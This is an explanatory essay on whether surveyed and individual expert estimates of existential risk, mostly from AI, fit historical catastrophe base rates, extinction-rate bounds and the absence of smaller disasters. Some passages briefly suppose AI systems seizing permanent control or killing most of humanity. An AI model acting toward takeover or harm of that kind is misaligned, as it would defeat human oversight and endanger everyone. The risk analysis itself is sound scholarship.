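# Can expert claims of a 5 percent existential risk be squared with the rarity of civilisation-scale disasters?

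## What does a 5 percent existential risk mean, and who states it?

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects. People who study such risks often put the chance at 5 percent or more, some for artificial intelligence (AI) alone and some for all causes together. Few disasters in recorded history killed even a tenth of the people then alive, and none ended the species or permanently crippled it. Many who compare the estimates with this record conclude that the estimates must be too high, because a danger that large should have left more traces.

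Three arguments, each based on different evidence, lead to this conclusion. The argument from survival is that humanity has come through every year so far without an existential catastrophe, so the yearly chance cannot be very large, at least if past dangers resemble today's.

The argument from missing smaller disasters concerns events well short of extinction. Earthquakes, wars and epidemics come in many sizes, and small ones are far more common than large ones. If engineered germs, for example, had a real chance of killing everyone, one might expect a fair number of engineered outbreaks that killed thousands or millions. This argument needs the extra assumption that the worst events are of the same kind as the smaller ones.

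The argument from failed warnings is about the people who make the estimates. Well-informed people also forecast ruin in earlier generations, and it did not come. That is evidence about how far to trust forecasters, and only indirectly about the risks from pathogens or AI. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks an AI takeover would either succeed completely or never start has a reason to discount the lack of small takeovers, but still has to account for the failed warnings.

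### The basic terms

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the book, explains that this includes extinction, as well as a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. Forecasting studies usually set the threshold at 10 percent of people, which today means more than 800 million deaths. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control and killed few people, that would be an existential catastrophe, but a table of past disasters ranked by deaths would not capture this kind of event.

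A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. A river that has flooded a town four times in two centuries has a base rate of one flood every fifty years. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, and a different class, such as all the rivers in the region, may give a different rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. A woman of ninety has a much higher hazard rate for death than a woman of thirty, although both have survived every year so far.

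A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. For example, a century without extinction has a probability of 95 percent if the risk is 5 percent a century, and 100 percent if there is no risk. The ratio is 0.95, so one century without extinction only slightly favours the hypothesis of no risk.

### Five percent of what, and by when?

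A 5 percent risk means little without a stated period and outcome. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance that the event happens within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, because humanity has to avoid it T years in a row. A 5 percent risk over 100 years therefore corresponds to about 0.05 percent a year, or roughly one in 2,000. A risk of 5 percent *a year* is about a hundred times as high, and would give humanity about even odds of lasting fourteen years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century.

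This conversion assumes a constant hazard rate, which is reasonable for asteroids but much less so for AI. People who fear AI generally expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when machines come to exceed human abilities. For them, a 5 percent risk over a century may mean almost no risk in most years and nearly all of the 5 percent within a decade or two. The yearly figure is still useful for comparing estimates that cover different periods, but it is not a forecast for any particular year.

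The period an estimate covers can also change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in its text, but its summary gives it as "this decade", which would leave only three or four years and more than double the yearly chance.

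The outcomes being estimated vary at least as much. Insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some headline figures concern far milder outcomes. Alongside the extinction estimates, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an expert panel's estimate of a 10 percent chance over five years of more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

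### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The most quoted figure of 5 percent comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that for the 2023 survey her team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part.

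Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. The third was the only one with a time limit, adding "within the next 100 years". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general wording, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

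One of the narrower wordings drew a median of 10 percent, higher than the broader wording did, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that these medians are imprecise. The difference between a median of 5 percent and one of 10 percent probably matters little.

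Respondents also divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016 the median researcher gave 5 percent to the "extremely bad" category, with human extinction as the example. That survey round had 352 respondents. The 2022 round had 738, and its medians were again 5 percent on most questions and 10 percent on one. The 5 percent figure is therefore about a decade old and predates today's chatbots.

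AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median on the general question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report with a full account of the results. The response rate was about 10 percent. Across the three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. These answers are two years old, and they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

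Answers to the same survey varied widely. The essayist Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that an outsider cannot defer to a consensus on this question because the field has none.

Critics have raised other objections to the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He had declined to take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. Others pointed to the project's funding from effective altruists, a movement concerned with AI risk, and suspected that researchers worried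 about AI were more willing to reply.

The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced it. This is a good answer from Grace to the suspicion about who replied. Dietterich also complains that most people who fill in such a form are not carrying out a careful risk analysis. That is harder to answer, and Grace does not really dispute it. She regards the numbers as rough estimates and defends them as evidence of what researchers believe, and the surveys seem sound enough for that purpose.

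### Individual estimates and smaller groups

Ord's table in *The Precipice*, the best-known attempt to cover every cause, puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about 1 in 6. Unaligned AI accounts for 1 in 10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers for about 1 in 30 each, and other human-made dangers together for 1 in 50. Nuclear war and climate change account for only 1 in 1,000 each. Ord warns that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the AI risk could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The forum post on his estimates describes even that margin as surprisingly narrow, and its author is unsure whether the AI figure includes deliberate misuse of AI or only systems that seize control themselves.

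Later writers have sometimes changed Ord's terms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates his total as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which narrows the outcome and shortens the period by about twenty years. For comparison, the paper's updated text gives a lower figure from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

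People who work on existential risk tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field, most of them concerned with AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. People who attend such a meeting already think the subject is important, so these figures don't represent experts in general. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of a permanent loss of control, and added that such a future need not be bad.

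The public statements of September 2026 covered much shorter periods. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he said this was his personal view, not the company's, and described the risk from current models as low. NDTV reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him. In August he had given CNN a range of 10 to 20 percent.

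*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent, with no period given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, as Scribner notes. When a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic experts about the period before 2050, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent, others thought the risk low, and another group said nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

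The table below puts the main figures side by side. The last column gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each of them.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Stated chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 (general wording) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | None | 5% (median) | Cannot convert |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (general wording) | Same | None | 10% (median) | Cannot convert |
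| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, all causes | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, from AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction, all causes | To 2100 | 5% (mean) | 0.07% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, all causes | To 2100 | 25% (median) | 0.4% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction, from AI | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
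| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, from AI, if nobody regulates or slows it | 3 years | 70% | 33% |

Hubinger's estimate is about twice as large as that of the Metaculus users, but about fifteen times as large when expressed as a risk per year, and it covers only one cause. An objection based on the historical record may therefore refute one estimate in the table but not another.

Since then, some warnings have become even more urgent. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking for himself. He sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone or something will overthrow the government. Neither event would necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and the magazine describes his timeline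 as an outlier even among people who share his fears. People will soon be able to check his warning, unlike the estimates in Ord's table.

### Degrees of belief, and when they add up

These numbers are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. A person who says 5 percent means that the event seems about as likely to him as drawing the one black ball from an urn of twenty. An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 1 in 300 by counting past fires, but there is no record of other civilisations with advanced AI in which to count extinctions. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". These guesses can also shift with the form of the question. Grace mentions that researchers studying a 2022 forecasting tournament found a group whose extinction figures fell almost a millionfold under a different prompt, though she doubts that the effect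 is common.

A 5 percent estimate that expresses a degree of belief should still respond to evidence. It should change when an observation is more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and decades without a catastrophe are such an observation. How much it should change depends on the likelihood ratio, which depends on the outcome and period the expert had in mind.

When one person estimates small risks from a few different causes, the total risk is close to their sum. Ord's four largest estimates sum to just under 19 percent. If the causes are independent, the exact method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one, 0.90 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98, which gives 0.82. That leaves a risk of about 18 percent, close to the 1 in 6 he states as his total. Someone who assigned 5 percent a century to each of twenty independent causes would be committed to a 64 percent chance of catastrophe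 per century, and should find that harder to believe than any one of the twenty estimates.

Different people's estimates of the same risk should not be added together. If ten researchers each put the risk from AI at 5 percent, their shared estimate is 5 percent, not 50. If one says 1 percent and another says 25, a reader has to weigh or average the two figures. Adding estimates for different causes, such as 5 percent for AI from an AI researcher and 5 percent for engineered germs from a biologist, is legitimate only if the reader believes every specialist. People who think a danger is large are more likely than others to make a career of studying it, so a specialist's estimate may be higher than other experts would give.

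## How often have very large disasters happened, and which claims does the record rule out?

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives a base rate for very large disasters. Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote a script that collected Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He left out genocides, because the death tolls of the surrounding wars often already include them, and technological disasters, because they killed far fewer people.

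Steinhardt's longer list has 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. His shorter list has the 17 events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity and lasted less than a decade. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives the figures for each of these 17 events.

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity | Kind |
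|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin's wars of unification | 230–221 BC | 2 million | 1.0% | War |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 14.9% | Epidemic |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–763 | 13 million | 4.6% | War |
| Great Famine | 1315–1317 | 8 million | 1.7% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 6 million | 1.3% | Famine |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% | Epidemic |
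| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% | Epidemic |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% | Famine |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% | Famine |
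| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% | Famine |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% | War |

Eleven of these events happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2 percent a year, or two a century. Six were famines, three were epidemics and two were wars. No earthquake, flood or volcanic eruption is on the shorter list.

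The rate of global catastrophes is harder to measure directly, because only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian killed a tenth of humanity or more, and both came before 1500. Steinhardt bases his figure on a pattern in which, above the 1 percent threshold, disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. If disasters that kill 1 percent of humanity have a 2 percent chance of happening each year, those that kill 10 percent should have a 0.2 percent chance, or happen about once in five centuries. Simply counting two events in about 2,250 years gives a somewhat lower rate of 0.1 percent a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance of no such event since 1500 is about one in three, so the gap does not contradict that rate.

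At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of a global catastrophe within a century is about 18 percent. Steinhardt uses the record alone to estimate a 5 percent chance over the next 25 years. He personally expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, so he does not treat the base rate as an upper limit.

### How far to trust the count

The true rates are probably higher than the counted ones, because chroniclers missed many early disasters or left no usable death toll. On the shorter list, the rate after 1500 is about six times the rate before it. Steinhardt suspects that better records, rather than a more dangerous world, explain most of the increase, because he sees the same jumps in the 1500s and the 1900s for every kind of disaster, including famine, which better farming should have made rarer. Lost records may also explain why smaller disasters appear less often than expected. Disasters that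 killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity were recorded at a rate of 8 percent a year, while the pattern among the larger ones implies 20 percent.

The rates also depend on the thresholds. The ten-year limit excludes the Taiping Rebellion in China, which lasted fourteen years, and the collapse of the native population of the Americas appears only as two Mexican epidemics. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961 is on the longer list but not the shorter one, though some historians put its toll above 30 million, which was then about one percent of humanity. Steinhardt admits that many of the older numbers rest on guesswork. An error of a factor of two in either rate would not be surprising.

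### The lull since about 1960

The longer list includes nine famines and five major wars from the first half of the twentieth century, but only the Great Chinese Famine and the Korean War from the second half. Epidemics declined less, from two to one, and COVID followed in 2019. Steinhardt attributes the drop in famines and wars to better food production and storage, which he hopes will last, and to a peace that depended on American power, which he fears is ending.

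Nothing on the shorter list is more recent than 1945. The lull since then could easily be luck rather than a sign of a safer world, because at 2 percent a year the chance of 80 years without such an event is 0.98^80, or about 0.20. A longer lull ran from the Deccan famine of 1630 to the Bengal famine of 1769, although the violent fall of China's Ming dynasty, which took too long to qualify, happened in between. Steinhardt also ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found no grounds in either to reject a constant rate.

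### Did the Toba eruption nearly end humanity?

Steinhardt mentions a prehistoric 97 percent fall in the human population, possibly caused by a volcanic eruption, which would be far worse than anything in the table. Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago in what was probably the largest eruption humans have lived through. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that it caused a volcanic winter of several years and brought our species close to extinction. Part of his evidence was that the DNA of living people suggested human populations had expanded rapidly from small numbers, at estimated dates that overlapped with the eruption.

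Later work has mostly contradicted him. The best climate evidence comes from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where each year leaves a pair of light and dark layers in the mud. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found the volcano's ash in these layers and reconstructed the climate of the surrounding years almost season by season. The eruption brought a drought of less than two years and cooling of perhaps half a degree, at most one degree. They conclude that it is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, where most of humanity then lived. They make an exception for places under thick ash, such as parts of India.

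Archaeologists have found evidence at several sites that people lived through the Toba eruption. A group in Ethiopia survived what seems to have been a longer dry season by eating more fish, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*. The University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption* describes evidence that people lived on the South African coast continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, also report continuous occupation much closer to the volcano.

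The genetic argument has also weakened. People outside Africa do show genetic signs of a bottleneck, a period in which only a small group left descendants. But in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks quotes a review by Chad Yost and colleagues in which newer estimates converge on about 50,000 years ago, long after the eruption. The likely cause is that only a small group left Africa, which requires no mass death. Hawks adds that the original match between the dates of the bottleneck and the eruption was a small overlap between two very wide ranges. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* estimates a large breeding population over several hundred thousand years, peaking at about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago, and the total population would have been higher.

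A volcanic winter severe enough to nearly wipe out humans should also have harmed other animals. Torosin, Raff and Hayes (2020), in *Testing the Effect of the Toba Volcanic Eruption on Population Sizes*, looked for signs of this in the DNA of 28 mammal species. Only humans, the Siberian roe deer and a Chinese monkey showed a population expansion at about the right time for a recovery from the eruption, and several primates from the forests near the volcano showed no bottleneck. The type of DNA they used can miss a short crash followed by a quick recovery, so these results are supporting evidence but don't settle the matter alone.

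Some researchers still link the Toba eruption to population losses. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the traces of people in south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that the eruption may have helped to wipe out the local population. But a 20,000-year gap is hard to attribute to one event, particularly when the climate was changing anyway. Even where people survived, they may not have left lasting descendants. According to *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, it is unclear whether the people who lived in India before the eruption contributed to the ancestry of Indians today.

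It now looks improbable that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humanity. Even if it did, one such event in 200,000 years implies a risk of 0.05 percent a century, which is one-hundredth of 5 percent.

### What humanity's long survival rules out

People have survived Toba and many other natural dangers, and how long they have survived limits the combined risk from all such dangers, including any that nobody has identified. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), which for small risks is practically the same as multiplying the chances of surviving each year. The oldest fossils that everyone accepts as modern humans are about 200,000 years old, so the limit rules out values of μ that would make 200,000 years of survival too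 improbable to believe.

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years it has existed. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit on the natural risk, and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. If we instead use the record of the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

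These limits correspond to about 0.7, 0.11 and 0.01 percent a century. The record rules out a natural extinction risk of 5 percent a century, because at that rate humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been less than one in 10^44.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Fossils suggest that a mammal species has at most about a two-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more common. By one estimate, they happen about once in 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the most cautious limit allows. Humans must have lived through several of them, so they evidently don't usually cause extinction.

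The calculation does not limit man-made risks, because it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over the whole period. For nearly all of those 200,000 years, nobody had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus. Suppose that a man-made danger appeared in 1946 and has since carried an extinction risk of 5 percent a year, which is high enough that it could end humanity within decades. Averaged over 200,000 years, that risk is only about 1 in 49,000 a year. This is well below the nearly certain limit of 1 in 14,000, so the calculation would not rule it out.

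Other species have already suffered from a new danger of this kind. Most large mammals had survived for a very long time before people reached their continents. According to Steinhardt, roughly a third of mammal species heavier than 10 kilograms disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal rate. Human hunters seem to have been the main cause in many regions, with climate change contributing. In Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, only about 5 percent disappeared. An estimate of the mammoth's chances based on its past survival would have been far too optimistic.

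The limit is also useful for dangers that are partly natural and partly man-made. For example, a natural disease might spread much further today because of air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the extinction risk from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors, and possibly more than 870 times. People can investigate whether modern conditions have increased the danger that much.

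Toby Ord co-wrote the paper, and his much higher total for the next century is consistent with these low limits because nearly all the risk in his table is man-made.

### What eighty quiet years rule out

Humanity has had nuclear weapons since 1945, so the record for man-made dangers covers only about 80 years, none of which brought an existential catastrophe. The table gives the chance of 80 years without such a catastrophe under several constant hazard rates. The last column shows how those 80 years change the beliefs of a reader who starts with a 50 percent belief in the stated risk and a 50 percent belief in no risk at all.

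| Risk of existential catastrophe | Chance of 80 quiet years | Belief in this risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a century | 0.96 | 49% |
| 1 in 6 a century | 0.86 | 46% |
| 5% a decade | 0.66 | 40% |
| 10% a decade | 0.43 | 30% |
| 5% a year | 0.017 | 1.6% |

The figures in the middle column are also likelihood ratios comparing each level of risk with no risk, because a world without risk would certainly have had no such disaster. A risk of 5 percent a year has a ratio of about 1 to 60, so only someone with very strong independent reasons should still believe that humanity has lived with such a risk since 1945. The record makes a risk of 5 percent a decade somewhat less credible and barely changes the credibility of a risk of 5 percent a century.

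More waiting would help very little. It would take about 1,350 quiet years to halve the odds that the risk is 5 percent per century, and about 4,500 to reduce them tenfold. A run of 80 quiet years would have a less than 5 percent chance of happening only if the constant risk exceeded about 3.7 percent a year. That equals a 98 percent chance of catastrophe per century, and hardly any expert claims that the world has been so dangerous since 1945.

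The length of the record matters as much as the size of the risk. If a danger of 5 percent a century had existed throughout 5,000 years of recorded history, the chance of escaping it the whole time would be only about 8 percent. Recorded history is therefore fairly strong evidence against a 5 percent estimate for wars or epidemics of the old kind, but almost no evidence against one for technologies that have existed for less than a human lifetime.

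Assuming a constant rate also favours the critic. The record tests only the total hazard over the past 80 years, and people who fear AI mostly place the danger in the years ahead, so the lack of past disasters barely counts against their estimates. If Hubinger's 10 percent a decade had applied since 1945, a record without such a disaster would be a little less likely than not, but his estimate did not cover decades as early as the 1950s.

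### Many separate risks of 5 percent

Some dangers arise once and then pass, such as a new kind of physics experiment or a confrontation between two governments. Suppose experts had given each of these a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation for good. Surviving one would be little evidence about whether they were right, but surviving a long series would be stronger evidence.

If 20 independent risks each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Someone who believed all 20 estimates should have expected one catastrophe on average, but should not be very surprised to see none. With 60 such risks, the expected number rises to three and the chance of seeing none falls below 0.05. A sceptic who could list 60 independent risks that were seriously estimated at 5 percent and have all passed without catastrophe would therefore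 have good evidence that such estimates are too high.

The dangers on that list would have to be separate, and the periods they cover would have to be over. Sixty warnings about nuclear war do not count as sixty risks if they all concern the same weapons and the same decades. A forecast that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 cannot yet count for or against such forecasts, because in 2026 most of that period is still to come.

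Separate dangers are independent only if the outcome of one would not change the probability of another. Past disasters were often not independent. Steinhardt notes that famine had already weakened Europeans when the Black Death arrived, and that famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion, in which drought, hunger and disease killed many of the victims. The same protection can also reduce several dangers. If governments are more careful than experts assume, or if societies recover more easily, many estimates will be too high for the same reason.

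Suppose the world is equally likely to be robust, with each danger having a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, or fragile, with each having a 9 percent chance. Before anything happens, the risk from any one danger is 5 percent, as before. But the chance that all 60 pass without catastrophe is now about 0.28, because a robust world is more likely than not to get through all 60. If a single hidden fact determined whether all the dangers led to catastrophe or none did, the chance would be 0.95.

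So shared causes make a quiet record less surprising and more informative about the next danger. After 60 quiet outcomes in the invented example, the world is almost certainly robust, and the estimate for danger number 61 should drop from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If each danger had its own independent 5 percent chance, the estimate for the 61st would still be 5 percent, whatever had happened with the others. A critic who cites old failed warnings against a new one therefore needs some connection between them, either in the dangers themselves or in the way experts estimated them.

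Eighty years without an existential catastrophe is only weak evidence against a risk of 5 percent a century. A stronger argument has to use smaller disasters, which could have happened many times and left survivors to record them. If a danger produced a hundred smaller disasters for every existential one, for example, a 5 percent risk per century would imply about four smaller disasters in 80 years, and the probability of seeing none would be less than 0.02.

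## Should a risk of extinction come with many smaller disasters?

In April 2020, soon after Ord's book came out, a commenter called Tobias wrote under the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord's figures seemed too high. He could not see how a pandemic would kill everyone in remote villages and submarines. He also asked why causes that each had a 3 percent chance of causing extinction had not killed something like 10 percent of people much more often. He was referring to Ord's entries for engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made dangers, and a group of other human-made dangers.

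Tobias had not read the book, and his summary was slightly wrong. Ord puts the last group at 1 in 50, and his figures also cover existential catastrophes short of extinction. The last group, for example, includes lasting dystopias, which might kill few people, as well as nanotechnology and contact with aliens. But the objection applies directly to engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30.

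### The replies in the forum thread

The first reply was that small engineered pandemics should appear only once many people can engineer germs, so their absence by 2020 was weak evidence. Michael Aird, who wrote the post and later built a public database of existential risk estimates, agreed and credited Richard Ngo with the reasoning. He thought the same reasoning applied to most of the other human-made dangers in the table, since Ord expects them to grow as technology develops.

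Another commenter denied that smaller disasters should be more common, and gave asteroids as an example. Only a narrow range of sizes would kill about a tenth of humanity, while every asteroid above that range would kill everyone. This commenter also thought the objection's reasoning leads to false conclusions. If disasters that kill 10 percent of people must be far more common than extinctions, then those that kill 1 percent must be far more common still, and so on. Someone who sees no unknown danger killing even 0.1 percent of people would have to conclude that unknown dangers carry almost no risk. That conclusion would have been badly wrong in 1917 or 1944, just before the Spanish flu and the atomic bomb.

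Tobias answered that past pandemics and wars fit the pattern he would expect, in which a few killed a large share of the people they reached, many more killed fewer, and none killed everyone. He added that unknown dangers do cause smaller disasters. Few people in 1900 foresaw the road deaths of the twentieth century, which he put at 60 million, or perhaps 0.5 percent of everyone alive over that time. He saw no reason why it should matter that these deaths came gradually, but it probably does, because people have decades to respond to a slow toll, and it has no obvious way of growing until it kills everyone.

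Aird replied that a forecaster in 1917 who expected a pandemic like the Spanish flu once in two centuries would sensibly have given it a 0.5 percent chance for the next year, even though the flu came. He said smaller nuclear events did come first, since two cities were bombed and many weapons tested years before any country had enough warheads to threaten everyone. He also quoted Ord's figures for asteroids, which put the chance of an impact in an average century at about 1 in 6,000 for those between 1 and 10 kilometres wide and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones. Not every asteroid in the smaller class would kill a tenth of humanity, but impacts from that class are 250 times as likely. The other commenter then withdrew the claim that disasters killing 10 percent of humanity should be less common than extinctions, and admitted that the Spanish flu and the bomb had been poor examples.

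The commenter still held that some causes have no "common mini-versions". An AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, and an experiment that ignited the atmosphere would not kill only a tenth. Unknown dangers might be especially likely to lack smaller versions, because people discover the others through theirs. Aird partly agreed but pointed out that a lack of smaller disasters is also evidence that there are few unknown dangers. By the end, both agreed that timing was the main weakness in Tobias's argument. Neither had estimated how much more common the smaller disasters should be.

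### What a power law implies

Under a power law, multiplying the size of an event by a fixed factor divides its frequency by a fixed factor. If disasters followed a power law, the number per century that kill at least a share s of humanity would be N(s) = k × s^(−α), where k is the number per century that kill everyone and the exponent α sets how fast frequency falls as size grows. Disasters at least ten times as deadly would be a tenth as common if α is 1, and about 40 percent as common if α is 0.4.

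Above the 1 percent threshold, the disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* roughly follow a power law with α equal to 1. If that pattern holds, a 3 percent chance per century of killing everyone implies about 0.3 events per century that kill at least 10 percent of people and about 3 that kill at least 1 percent. Steinhardt's record has about 0.2 and 2 per century from all causes combined. A single risk in Ord's table would therefore have to cause large disasters more often than all the wars, famines and epidemics of the past five centuries did.

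Tobias weakened his case by choosing a threshold of 10 percent of humanity killed. If engineered pandemics had carried this risk since 1945, the expected number reaching that threshold by now would be 0.24, and the chance of seeing none would be 79 percent. At a 1 percent threshold, the expected number would be 2.4 and the chance of none would fall to 9 percent. At 0.1 percent, which today means about 8 million deaths, the expected number would be 24. Nobody has confirmed one, though the origin of COVID remains in dispute.

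The same line also extends to larger disasters. If disasters that kill a tenth of humanity come 0.2 times a century, those that kill everyone should come 0.02 times, a 2 percent chance of extinction per century from the ordinary causes in the history books. That estimate is too high, so its closeness to 5 percent doesn't support the experts. Modern humans have existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years, depending on which fossils one counts, and a 2 percent risk per century implies 40 to 60 extinctions in that time. The line must therefore bend downward somewhere between a tenth of humanity and all of it.

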